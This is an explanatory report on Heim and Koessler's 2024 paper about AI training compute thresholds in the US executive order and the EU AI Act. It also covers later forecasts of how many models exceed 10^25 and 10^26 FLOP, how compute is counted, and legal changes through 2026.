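# Heim and Koessler's 2024 paper on training compute thresholds, and how many AI models have crossed them

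## What the 2024 paper said about the two thresholds

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The similar-looking unit FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law imposes duties on a model's developer. By the summer of 2024, the two important thresholds were 10^26 operations in US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, and 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act.

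Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, analysed both thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Heim wrote a first version alone in April 2024, with a long appendix of opinionated answers to common questions. Koessler joined him for the fuller paper, which followed in the middle of that year.

Heim and Koessler made no numerical forecast of how many models would cross either threshold. They gave a count for July 2024 and a growth rate for training compute, both based on data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. Forecasts of the count came only in 2025, from GovAI, Epoch AI, and Erben, Negele and colleagues. The last of these appeared in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission that Heim co-wrote and that has the same main title as the 2024 paper.

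Heim and Koessler illustrate the scale with one A100, a common Nvidia AI chip, which would perform 1.9 x 10^20 FLOP in a week if it ran constantly at its top speed of 312 trillion operations a second. Real training runs don't reach that speed. Even at top speed, a single A100 would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP and ten thousand to reach 10^26. Developers reach these totals in months by running many thousands of chips at once.

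### A first filter

Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute thresholds to pick out, from a great many models, the few that deserve a closer look. They think compute alone is a poor guide for deciding which safety measures a developer must then take. In their view, a model above the threshold should trigger a notification, then evaluations and risk assessments, and the results of those should inform the measures.

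Heim and Koessler's reasons for using compute as the filter are mostly practical. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, which can do more harm. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, because the developer has to reserve the chips, and outsiders can check the figure. A developer that uses less compute to stay under a threshold gets a worse model. Because compute costs money, a high threshold applies to developers who can afford to comply. In the April version, Heim compared a compute threshold to the 3.5-ton line in vehicle rules and the distance that boats must keep from whales, which are crude numbers but useful for a first sorting.

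Most alternatives to training compute are available too late. Evaluations of a model's capabilities track risk more closely, but a developer can run them only after the model exists. Small changes in a question's wording can also shift the results, and a company could tune its model to do badly. Direct estimates of risk would be ideal, but there is little historical data to base them on. User numbers are hard to know before release.

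Heim and Koessler also considered effective compute, which adjusts for better training methods. If a new method gets the same performance from a quarter of the operations, each operation counts as four. They called the idea highly promising but advised against using it in regulation yet, because researchers don't agree on which measure of performance to use or when in a model's life to apply it.

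In April, Heim rated the correlation between training compute and risk "medium to high", but he and Koessler lowered the rating to "medium" in their joint paper. Their argument for using compute as a first filter mostly still holds, because proper tests afterwards can correct false alarms. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious problem, because a model trained on too little compute to be flagged would not go on to those tests.

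### The two triggers

The American trigger is in section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023). It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Companies developing such models, or showing an intent to, had to tell the federal government about:

- training under way or planned, and the security around it;
- who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its outputs) and how they protected them;
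- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out harmful behaviour, and any steps taken in response.

These were duties to report. Nothing in them stopped a company from training or releasing a model.

The 10^26 threshold applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions for reporting, which the order required the Secretary to do and to update regularly. A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained primarily on biological sequence data. Heim disliked the lower threshold because models had already crossed it, and because a developer could avoid it by mixing in enough other data that the biological data was no longer "primary".

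Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days. The whole order is now defunct, according to its entry in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

The EU threshold applies to general-purpose AI models, which the AI Act defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that such a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The model then falls into the Act's stricter class of models "with systemic risk", or systemic-risk models for short. The European Commission can also place a model in this class, whatever its compute, if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. This lets the EU catch some models that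 a compute threshold alone would miss.

According to *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, "cumulative" compute includes the compute of all activities meant to improve the model before deployment. Its examples are pre-training (the first large run, in which a model learns from a broad body of data), fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic data. The order had no such list, but it counted integer operations, which the Act, read literally, does not. Heim preferred the order's wording on that point because he found it more flexible.

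Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model remains classified as a systemic-risk model. The Commission must also publish a list of these models and keep it current.

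Under Article 55, the developer must then evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. These duties did not yet apply in 2024, as they took effect on 2 August 2025.

Heim and Koessler interpreted the tenfold gap between the two thresholds as a difference in aim. The US set its threshold of 10^26 above the frontier, to catch the next generation of models and none of the existing ones. The EU set its threshold of 10^25 at the frontier, where it caught the best models already in use. In the April version, Heim wrote that a regulator who picks 10^25 has judged that models like GPT-4 and Gemini, then the leading systems of OpenAI and Google, should be under the rules, while one who picks 10^26 has judged that no current model is a significant concern, even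 after later improvements.

The claim about the European threshold is well supported by the AI Act, whose preamble defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The claim about the American threshold is more of an inference, because Section 4.2 of the executive order gives the number without a reason.

### What a crossing cost

Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26. They assume a fixed price of one dollar per 1.4 x 10^18 operations, approximately.

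That price is low. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for large training runs in 2024, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If a run achieves 40% of that speed, $7 million works out to about $1 per chip-hour, or $2 if the developer uses 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed. That also leaves little money for salaries, data or experiments before the final run.

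In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, the European Commission cited Epoch AI in estimating that a 10^25 FLOP training run costs tens of millions of euros. The $7 million figure is therefore probably a lower bound. The difference affects estimates of how many developers can afford to cross the threshold, because a company that can spend $7 million on a single run may well be unable to spend $40 million.

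### The count in July 2024

Heim and Koessler found one model, Inflection AI's Inflection-2, whose developer had officially reported crossing 10^25 FLOP. Estimates put several others above that threshold, and Heim and Koessler thought there might be "a handful more". They found no model reported to have crossed 10^26 FLOP.

The baseline for the lower threshold is a mix of a developer's own statement, outsiders' estimates and a guess, not a single number. Developers often don't disclose their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Heim recommended doing this by putting a model's design details into a formula. For an ordinary language model, the rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (a number the model learns) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text.

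Heim acknowledged that there was no standard method for measuring training compute, but thought that exact accuracy mattered little when compute was growing by factors of ten. That seems right for a regulator who wants to know roughly who is at the frontier, but errors matter more when counting models. If a model's compute is estimated at 8 x 10^24 and the true figure is twice that, the model is above the European threshold, and several such models can change a small count a lot.

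The European Commission gave a similarly loose figure in its questions and answers, writing that "a handful of companies" were developing systemic-risk models. This is a count of companies, each of which can have several models.

### What Heim and Koessler expected

Heim and Koessler expected training compute to keep growing about fourfold a year, a trend they took from Epoch AI. At that rate, compute grows tenfold, the gap between the two thresholds, in roughly twenty months. Estimating how many models will cross the thresholds also requires knowing how many developers are training large models, how many each of them trains, and how far they trail the largest run.

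Heim and Koessler expected more developers to come into scope over time, including less wealthy ones, because the same money buys more operations each year as chips improve. Start-ups and academics would eventually reach a threshold that only the richest companies could reach in 2024. Heim and Koessler saw this as a problem of regulatory burden, since cheaper chips let more people train a 10^25 model without making the model any more dangerous. They therefore criticised the Act's instruction to update its threshold in light of "increased hardware efficiency", which they thought might rest on a misunderstanding of the effects of better hardware.

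Heim and Koessler also expected the thresholds to need revision, but did not say in which direction. Better training methods are a reason to lower a threshold, since a given level of capability then takes less compute. Reasons to raise it include a better understanding of which models are really dangerous, a society that has learned to cope with them, and the burden of supervising a growing number of small developers. They thought a threshold would have to fall no faster than training methods improve, and might not need to fall at all. They wanted the US to review its threshold at least every couple of months. They also described a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the compute of the largest model to date.

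In the April version, Heim also estimated the compute used in post-training, which improves a pre-trained model through methods such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. He put it at perhaps 1% of pre-training compute, and up to about 10% in the largest case he knew of. Pre-training compute would then closely approximate the total, and he recommended counting only that. He pointed out that customers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so a rule that counted every round would produce a great many reports. His recommendation conflicts with the AI Act, which counts cumulative compute, but the two methods should disagree only about models very near the threshold as long as post-training compute stays small.

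He estimated that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, and he wanted regulators to leave a safety margin for it when they choose a threshold. But he doubted that post-training could let a model skip several generations of growth in compute.

Heim and Koessler expected that if the link between compute and risk weakened, it would weaken gradually. Regulators would then have time to add a second measure to the threshold, either capability evaluations to be sure of catching the most capable models or user numbers to catch the most widely used ones.

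## How the number of models above a threshold was forecast

The size and growth rate of the largest training run are enough to estimate when a model will first cross a threshold. If the largest run so far used 2.5 x 10^25 FLOP and that record grows fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler expected, the first run of 10^26 FLOP will come a year later.

The growth rate doesn't show how many models will follow, because the record would be the same whether one company was far ahead of everyone else or ten companies trained models of nearly the same size within a few months.

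The count also depends on how far the largest training run exceeds the threshold. Small runs are much more common than large ones, so only a few runs cross a threshold set near the size of the largest. If the compute used in the largest run grows fourfold a year, it will be sixteen times higher after two years, and mid-sized runs will cross the threshold too. The number of models crossing each year can therefore rise even if no new company enters the field.

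### The European Commission study

The Commission study *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Alexander Erben, Max Negele, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla, gave the widest range. They used Epoch AI's data and two mathematical functions to project how many models in total would be above 10^25 FLOP by August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. Their confidence intervals run from 25 to 2,007 models.

The top of that range is 80 times the bottom, although the first and last dates are only a year apart. Growth between the dates explains a little of the width, but most of it is uncertainty. A regulator could not use such a range to decide how many people to hire. The study also appeared after the first of the three dates had passed, in the October 2025 *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*.

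Erben and colleagues used the forecast to argue that a regulator with limited staff could face hundreds of models above 10^25 by 2026 if the aggressive projections came true. They think compute thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Even their lowest projection, 25 models, is above that, so the argument doesn't depend on the higher projections. They recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26.

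### Dividing up the compute

Kumar and Manning of GovAI had published *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* a few months earlier, in April 2025. They started from the supply of compute and worked down to the number of models it could produce. Their calculation has four main inputs:

1. the total compute available for AI, which grows 4.1x a year;
2. the share of it that developers spend on training, as opposed to running finished models for users;
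3. the split of training compute between models of different sizes;
4. the largest-model share, which is the fraction of a year's total training compute that goes into that year's largest model.

The largest-model share sets the size of the biggest model, and the split by size determines how much compute goes to smaller models. Dividing the compute for each size range by the size of a typical model in that range gives the number of models. For example, if models of about 2 x 10^25 FLOP receive 2 x 10^26 FLOP in total, there are ten such models.

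Kumar and Manning also drew on Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, for a slower growth rate of 3.4x a year and a training share of 40%. Over four years, the difference between 3.4x and 4.1x compounds to a factor of about two.

An error in the training share affects the forecast less. If developers spent only half as much of their compute on training as the forecast assumes, each model would be trained with half as much compute. With training compute growing 4.1x a year, models would reach a given threshold about six months later.

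Newer evidence suggests that 40% may be a little high, at least for OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between serving users and R&D. The R&D half has to cover experiments as well as training the models that OpenAI releases.

Kumar and Manning forecast that 77 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, with a 90% interval (the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile) of 51 to 119. They expected 24 models above 10^26 FLOP (12 to 38). For the end of 2028, their 90% intervals were 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26. They found that each year brings more new models than the year before.

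They tested the method on data from 2020 to 2023 and checked their figure for 2024 against Epoch AI's list of large models. The test on earlier years can show whether the general approach works, but it is weak evidence about the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds. GPT-4, probably the first model above 10^25, came out only in March 2023, and no model was known to be above 10^26 by the end of that year.

### Why the intervals are wide

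A simplified version of Kumar and Manning's calculation shows how much the forecast depends on the largest model's share of training compute. This version assumes that 90% of a year's training compute goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest. It also assumes, for illustration, that their sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that as many models lie between 10% and 20% of the largest as between 20% and 40%.

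The average model in this group is then about 39% as large as the largest one (0.9 divided by the natural logarithm of 10). If the largest model takes a share *s* of all training compute, the average model takes 0.39*s*. The number of models needed to use up 90% of the compute is therefore:

number of models = 0.9 / (0.39 x *s*) ≈ 2.3 / *s*

For the same total compute, there are about 46 models near the frontier at a share of 5%, about 14 at 16%, and about 5 at 50%.

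For a fixed threshold, the largest-model share also affects whether models are big enough to cross. Take a year in which all training runs together use 10^27 FLOP. If the share is 5%, the largest model uses 5 x 10^25, so about 32 of the 46 models exceed 10^25 and none exceeds 10^26. If the share is 50%, the largest model uses 5 x 10^26. All five models near the frontier then exceed 10^25, and about three exceed 10^26. (The remaining 10% of the compute could add a few smaller models above 10^25.)

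With ten times as much compute, the result at 10^26 reverses, and about 32 models exceed the threshold at a share of 5%, compared with five at a share of 50%. Concentrating compute helps models reach a threshold that is still at the frontier, but reduces the number that exceed it once the frontier has moved well beyond it.

Even a forecaster who knew next year's total training compute exactly could predict a number of models above a threshold that was several times too high or too low. Kumar and Manning's intervals are narrower than the ninefold spread between 5 and 46, partly because they forecast cumulative counts, which include models that already exist.

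### Epoch AI's three scenarios

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) followed at the end of May. It covers notable models, which Epoch AI selects for their citations, cost, use, performance or historical importance, and it counts each new training run once.

Three of the forecast's six inputs determine the size of the largest run: the cost of the computing cluster, the computing speed per dollar, and the length of the run. Epoch AI starts from a cluster costing about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025. At roughly $36,000 per H100 chip, including servers and networking, that buys about 83,000 chips. If they run for 100 days at 40% of their top 16-bit speed, they perform about 3 x 10^26 operations. In the median scenario, spending grows about 3x a year, speed per dollar 1.3x, and run length 1.13x. Together, these roughly sustain the past growth in training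 compute of 4.6x a year.

The other three inputs turn the largest run into a count:

- **The historical spread of sizes.** Epoch AI takes the sizes of notable models from 2010 to 2024, relative to the largest run of their time. A few models are near the top and many are far below it.
- **The number of models near the largest run**, meaning those with more than 10% of its compute. Epoch AI reshapes the top of the historical spread to match this number.
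- **The total number of notable models per year.** Epoch AI draws this many models at random from the reshaped spread and counts those above the threshold.

Epoch AI varies three of the inputs between a median, a conservative and an aggressive scenario:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models per year in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
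| Models near the largest run in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Models above 10^26 by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the median scenario, 10 models are above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and 80 by 2028. The count triples in the first year and then grows by a smaller factor each year, although the number of new models added each year keeps rising.

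In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they are already building and then stop increasing their spending. The number of models above 10^26 FLOP still reaches 61 by 2030, because by then even developers well behind the leaders can afford that much compute. A slowdown at the frontier would therefore delay growth in the number of models but not stop it.

The aggressive scenario is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast, and Epoch AI calls it plausible but unlikely. After checking how much electricity all the projected training runs would need, Epoch AI cut its preliminary spending figures for 2030. It reduced the median figure of about $300 billion by a third and the aggressive figure of about $2 trillion by half. Even after the cut, the aggressive scenario needs about 700 gigawatts for training in 2030, while Epoch AI expects around 100 gigawatts for all AI data centres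 by then.

Epoch AI gives an 80% interval around each scenario, but it reflects only the uncertainty in the three inputs that stay the same across scenarios. Epoch AI does not assign probabilities to the scenarios, so the range of 10 to 80 models is not comparable to Kumar and Manning's 90% interval.

In the early years, the forecast count depends heavily on how many models are near the largest training run. By 2030, this hardly affects the count above 10^26 FLOP, because most models over that threshold are far below the largest run. The total number of models and the spread of their sizes matter more by then. Using the spread from 2017 instead of the one from 2010 can change the count by up to a factor of two.

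The total number of models is perhaps the least certain input. The median scenario assumes it grows 18% a year, the average since 2010, but the number of notable models with known training compute has fallen slightly since 2021. Epoch AI thinks this is mostly an artefact of its data, since small models can take years to collect enough citations to qualify as notable, and companies now publish less about their training. It accepts that some of the fall may be real, and if much of it is, the median forecast is too high.

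The forecast may also undercount the total number of models, because models far below the frontier are less likely to be notable. Epoch AI estimates that it could be missing three-quarters or more of the models trained with 100 to 1,000 times less compute than the frontier. In the median scenario, models above 10^28 FLOP appear in 2028, so by 2030 a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would be at least 100 times below the frontier.

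Epoch AI tested a simpler version of its method on past data. Its forecasts of the number of new models in 2024 were off by an average of 5 across four high thresholds when it used data up to 2022, and by 8.5 when it used data up to 2019. An error of 5 is tolerable for a forecast of 80 models but large for a forecast of 10. The test extended the trend in training compute directly instead of rebuilding it from spending, chips and the length of training runs, so it doesn't show how well Epoch AI can predict those. The forecast also doesn't account for developers changing their plans because of the regulation.

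### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | What it counts | Threshold | Nearer date | Later date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erben and colleagues | All models, cumulative | 10^25 | 25 to 2,007, from August 2025 to August 2026 | none |
| Kumar and Manning | Foundation models (large models with many uses), cumulative | 10^25 | 77 (51 to 119) at the end of 2026 | 103 to 306 at the end of 2028 |
| Kumar and Manning | Foundation models, cumulative | 10^26 | 24 (12 to 38) at the end of 2026 | 45 to 148 at the end of 2028 |
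| Epoch AI | Notable models with a new training run, cumulative | 10^26 | about 30 (10 to 80 across scenarios) at the start of 2027 | 235 (61 to 528 across scenarios) at the start of 2030 |

The two forecasts are easiest to compare at the 10^26 threshold around the turn of 2027, when Kumar and Manning's median is 24 models and Epoch AI's is about 30. The forecasts then diverge. Epoch AI's median rises from 80 at the start of 2028 to 235 at the start of 2030. At a constant growth rate, it would be about 137 at the end of 2028, near the top of Kumar and Manning's interval.

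The agreement for 2027 is reassuring, but the two forecasts are not fully independent. They assume similar growth in compute, and Kumar and Manning used Epoch AI's list as a check. Sevilla, who co-wrote the Commission study, also co-founded Epoch AI, and Erben and Dean commented on a draft of Epoch AI's forecast. A shared mistake about the growth of compute could skew the forecasts in the same direction.

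### Thresholds tied to the largest model

Raising the European threshold to 10^26 would offset only about twenty months of growth in compute. In both median forecasts, more than 20 models exceed 10^26 by the end of 2026, which is already more than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues think a threshold should capture.

Kumar and Manning also examined a moving threshold like the one Heim and Koessler had described, set at a tenth of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 models above it a year from 2025 to 2028, with almost no growth. As in the formula 2.3 / *s*, the count doesn't depend on total compute, and it changes only if developers divide their compute differently.

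Epoch AI's median scenario has fewer models in this group. The count reaches 11 a year only in 2030, and working back from there at the scenario's assumed growth of 11% a year gives about 7 in 2025 and 9 in 2028. The scenario's total training compute is about five times the largest run, so the largest model's share is 20%. With that share, the formula gives 11 or 12 models, close to Epoch AI's figure for 2030. So a moving threshold keeps the number of models fairly steady, but forecasts of that number still differ by nearly a factor of two.

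Erben and colleagues saw the appeal of a threshold that adjusts itself, but listed several problems. Developers would find it harder to plan, because a competitor's training run could change their legal position. Leading companies could time their disclosures to move the threshold. A rising threshold could also miss models that become dangerous through better training methods rather than more compute.

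If one company trained a model with more than ten times the compute of any other, every other new model would fall below the threshold, even though none of them had become safer. Erben and colleagues suggested basing the threshold on the general trend among frontier models instead of the single largest run, which would reduce this effect. They leaned towards having a permanent expert body keep the threshold under review and consider, among other things, how many models it covers.

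## What counts as a model above the threshold

Anyone checking these forecasts first has to decide which models to count. A model with 8 x 10^24 FLOP of pre-training may be above or below the European threshold, depending on how its developer measures compute and which later stages of training the total includes. A company may also sell one trained model under several names, or not offer it in Europe.

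Most of the EU's guidance on what counts as a model above the threshold is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, but they don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

### Two ways to measure

One method is the rule of thumb that Heim recommended:

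training compute ≈ 6 x active parameters x training tokens

For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 x (4.05 x 10^11) x (1.56 x 10^13) ≈ 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP

The formula leaves out the computation that relates the tokens in a text to each other, which grows with the length of the text. Most of Llama's training used texts of about 8,000 tokens, and about 5% used texts of 131,000. Erben and colleagues include this computation in a detailed calculation and get 4.06 x 10^25. That is about 7% higher than the formula's result, and both figures are well above the European threshold.

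The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the European threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give 6 x 10^25 FLOP and wrongly put the model above the threshold.

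The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips x top speed per chip x training time x utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their top speed that the chips achieve, typically 20% to 60% for language models. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, those chips would need about 68 days to perform 3.8 x 10^25 operations. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, so a developer who switches to 8-bit arithmetic can cross the threshold in about half the time on the same chips.

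The parameter formula requires design details that many companies keep secret. The hardware formula also counts work such as generating training data, if that work runs on the developer's own chips, but it can't distinguish one kind of work from another. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware formula for regulation, mainly because it is simple and reveals less about a company's methods.

For 23 models in Epoch AI's database, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A model measured at 8 x 10^24 FLOP by one method could therefore be measured at 1.1 x 10^25 by the other. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both figures and use the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which here is about 9.5 x 10^24, just below the 10^25 threshold. The Commission accepts either method if the developer judges the result accurate to within 30%, so a developer could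 report 8 x 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 x 10^25.

Such errors can raise or lower a count. If model sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and every measurement is 1.4 times too high, about 15% of the models in the tenfold range below the threshold will be counted as above it.

### Pre-training alone or all training

Heim and Koessler kept Heim's advice to count only pre-training compute, and his estimate that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pre-training. The highest figure they gave was about 14%, apart from about 200% for Swift, a small robotics model. They also pointed out that scaling laws, the measured relationships between compute and performance, describe pre-training compute, and they saw no empirical basis for a threshold that included later stages.

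The 1% figure was reasonable for the methods of the time. Erben and colleagues roughly estimated that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on example answers takes 3.5 x 10^23 FLOP, which is also about 1%. Some methods use far less compute. The Allen Institute for AI built Tülu 405B on top of Llama and trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. This step took about 5 x 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the original training compute, and raised the model's average score across a set of tests from 58.2 to 61.2.

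Reinforcement learning can take much more compute, because the model has to produce many attempts at a problem before it can learn from them. An extreme case is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for the board game Go, which learned by playing against itself. Producing each move took about 5.4 x 10^13 FLOP, while learning from it took about 10^11 FLOP, some 500 times less. A formula that counted only the learning would miss nearly all of the compute.

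The share of compute used for post-training varies by model. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 and released in January 2025. Post-training took about 20% of its total compute, or about a quarter as much as pre-training. In December 2025, DeepSeek reported that post-training for its V3.2 model had used more than 10% as much compute as pre-training. In July 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, described Grok 4's reinforcement learning as being at the scale of pre-training.

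A hypothetical model with 8.5 x 10^24 FLOP of pre-training shows when the choice matters:

| Post-training compute | Total compute | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 8.5 x 10^24 | No |
| 1% of pre-training | 8.6 x 10^24 | No |
| 14% of pre-training | 9.7 x 10^24 | No |
| 25% of pre-training, as for DeepSeek-R1 | 1.06 x 10^25 | Yes |
| 100% of pre-training | 1.7 x 10^25 | Yes |

R1 is below the threshold, at about 4 x 10^24 FLOP. But if every developer used R1's ratio of post-training to pre-training compute, models with between 8 x 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP of pre-training would cross the threshold only because of post-training. Assuming the same even spread of sizes, they make up about 10% of models with between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP of pre-training. If post-training used as much compute as pre-training, the share would be about 30%.

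A European count should use cumulative compute, because Recital 111 of the AI Act calls for it. Erben and colleagues also recommended including compute by default, although Heim had argued the opposite a year earlier. Erben and colleagues wrote that they would probably not have foreseen the shift towards post-training if they had done their analysis a year earlier.

The argument from scaling laws is still partly right. Post-training improved R1's reasoning far more than its share of the compute would suggest, so total compute is not a precise measure of capability. But counting only pre-training would give R1 the same compute figure as V3, the model it was built on.

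Erben and colleagues weakened their own rule with an exemption. Developers would not have to track in detail any operations that together used less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asked. A developer whose model had a true total of 1.2 x 10^25 could leave out 19% and report 9.7 x 10^24, which is below 10^25. The Commission did not adopt this exemption.

### What else goes into the total

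"All compute that contributed to the model" could include almost everything a company has ever run. The Commission draws the boundary differently from Erben and colleagues in several places:

| Compute used for | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic training data that the developer keeps private | Usually leave out, because the data could train other models too | Count, including data the developer generated and threw away |
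| Training a larger "teacher" model whose outputs train a smaller one | Leave out, but count the cost of running the teacher for this purpose | Leave out |
| Combining existing models into a mixture-of-experts model | Count only the largest of them | Count the training of all of them |
| Failed experiments | Leave out | Leave out |

If a developer generates 100 synthetic answers and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100. It excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell that data from other public text.

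Compute counts differ most when a developer combines models. Suppose a developer separately trains ten models with 5 x 10^24 FLOP each and joins them into one. Erben and colleagues would record 5 x 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, while the Commission would record 5 x 10^25, well above it. Erben and colleagues chose the lower figure because joining models seems to add little new capability, but they acknowledged that a developer could use this rule to hide compute.

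A small model can gain much of a large model's ability by training on its answers. The developer doesn't have to include the large model's training compute in the small model's total, so fewer models count as above the threshold.

### One model or several

Companies often release a model, update it every few months, and offer faster or cheaper versions alongside it. The Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as one model, both before and after release. Counting product names would therefore overstate the number of models. Epoch AI's forecast similarly counts each new training run once.

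A model can cross the threshold after its release. The Commission expects developers to track cumulative compute throughout a model's life and to notify it if the total reaches the threshold. For example, a model released at 9 x 10^24 FLOP could cross the threshold a year later through updates, without a new pre-training run.

Different rules apply when another company modifies the model. That company generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 x 10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure for a systemic-risk model, the limit is a third of the legal threshold, about 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP. A new model made by modifying a systemic-risk model is also presumed to pose systemic risk.

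The Commission expects few modifications to reach this limit for now. Three months before the guidelines came out, Kumar and Manning warned that their forecast might be too low because the law could also cover companies that adapt existing models. They gave the example of a company that adds software around a model, but this takes no training compute, so it wouldn't normally create a new model under the Commission's test.

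### Which models the law covers

Kumar and Manning were unsure whether image and video generators would count as general-purpose models. The Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. It makes exceptions for models that can do only a narrow range of tasks, such as transcribing speech, composing music or forecasting the weather. A weather model could therefore exceed 10^25 FLOP without being classed as a systemic-risk model.

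A model also has to be on the EU market to count. Unreleased research models are normally outside the Act, but the Commission treats internal use as a release if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. Some unreleased models therefore belong in the legal count, although outsiders may not know about them. The Commission may know about others early, because developers have to estimate a model's compute before the large pre-training run starts and notify the Commission if the estimate is above the threshold.

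A European count excludes models available only in China or the US, which Kumar and Manning gave as a reason their forecast could be too high. But a model can still count even if its developer refuses to sell it in Europe. If the developer clearly excludes the EU and another company builds the model into a product there anyway, the Commission regards that other company as the provider.

The count includes models released before 2 August 2025, although their developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Counting only models with duties already in force would leave out most of the early ones to cross the threshold.

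A developer whose model crosses the threshold can also get an exemption by persuading the Commission that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission considers the model's test results and how far its compute exceeds 10^25, but it does not accept safety measures as a reason for an exemption. The developer still has to meet its duties while the Commission decides. The Commission expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise over time. As frontier models move further above 10^25, more developers should be able to argue for an exemption, so the number of systemic-risk models could grow more slowly than the number of models above the threshold.

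### Changes in the law since 2024

The American threshold that Heim and Koessler analysed lasted less than fifteen months, until President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. A week earlier, the Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule that also used 10^26 operations to define the models it covered. Kumar and Manning made their forecast at 10^26 with this rule in mind. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework.

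Two states later adopted the same threshold. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. That total includes the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also uses 10^26. A count of models above 10^26 operations therefore still has legal meaning in the US.

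The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months.

The EU amended other parts of the Act, and the changes entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the changes gave companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk AI systems but did not suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models. The threshold was apparently still 10^25 in December 2026.

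### Whether a fixed threshold can last

The 10^26 threshold that Erben and colleagues proposed would also exclude older models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, that they think probably pose no systemic risk. They wanted the regulator to review the threshold twice a year and to allow for compute doubling between reviews. They would lower it only as a last resort, even if better methods let developers do more with less compute, because doing so would bring in many old models.

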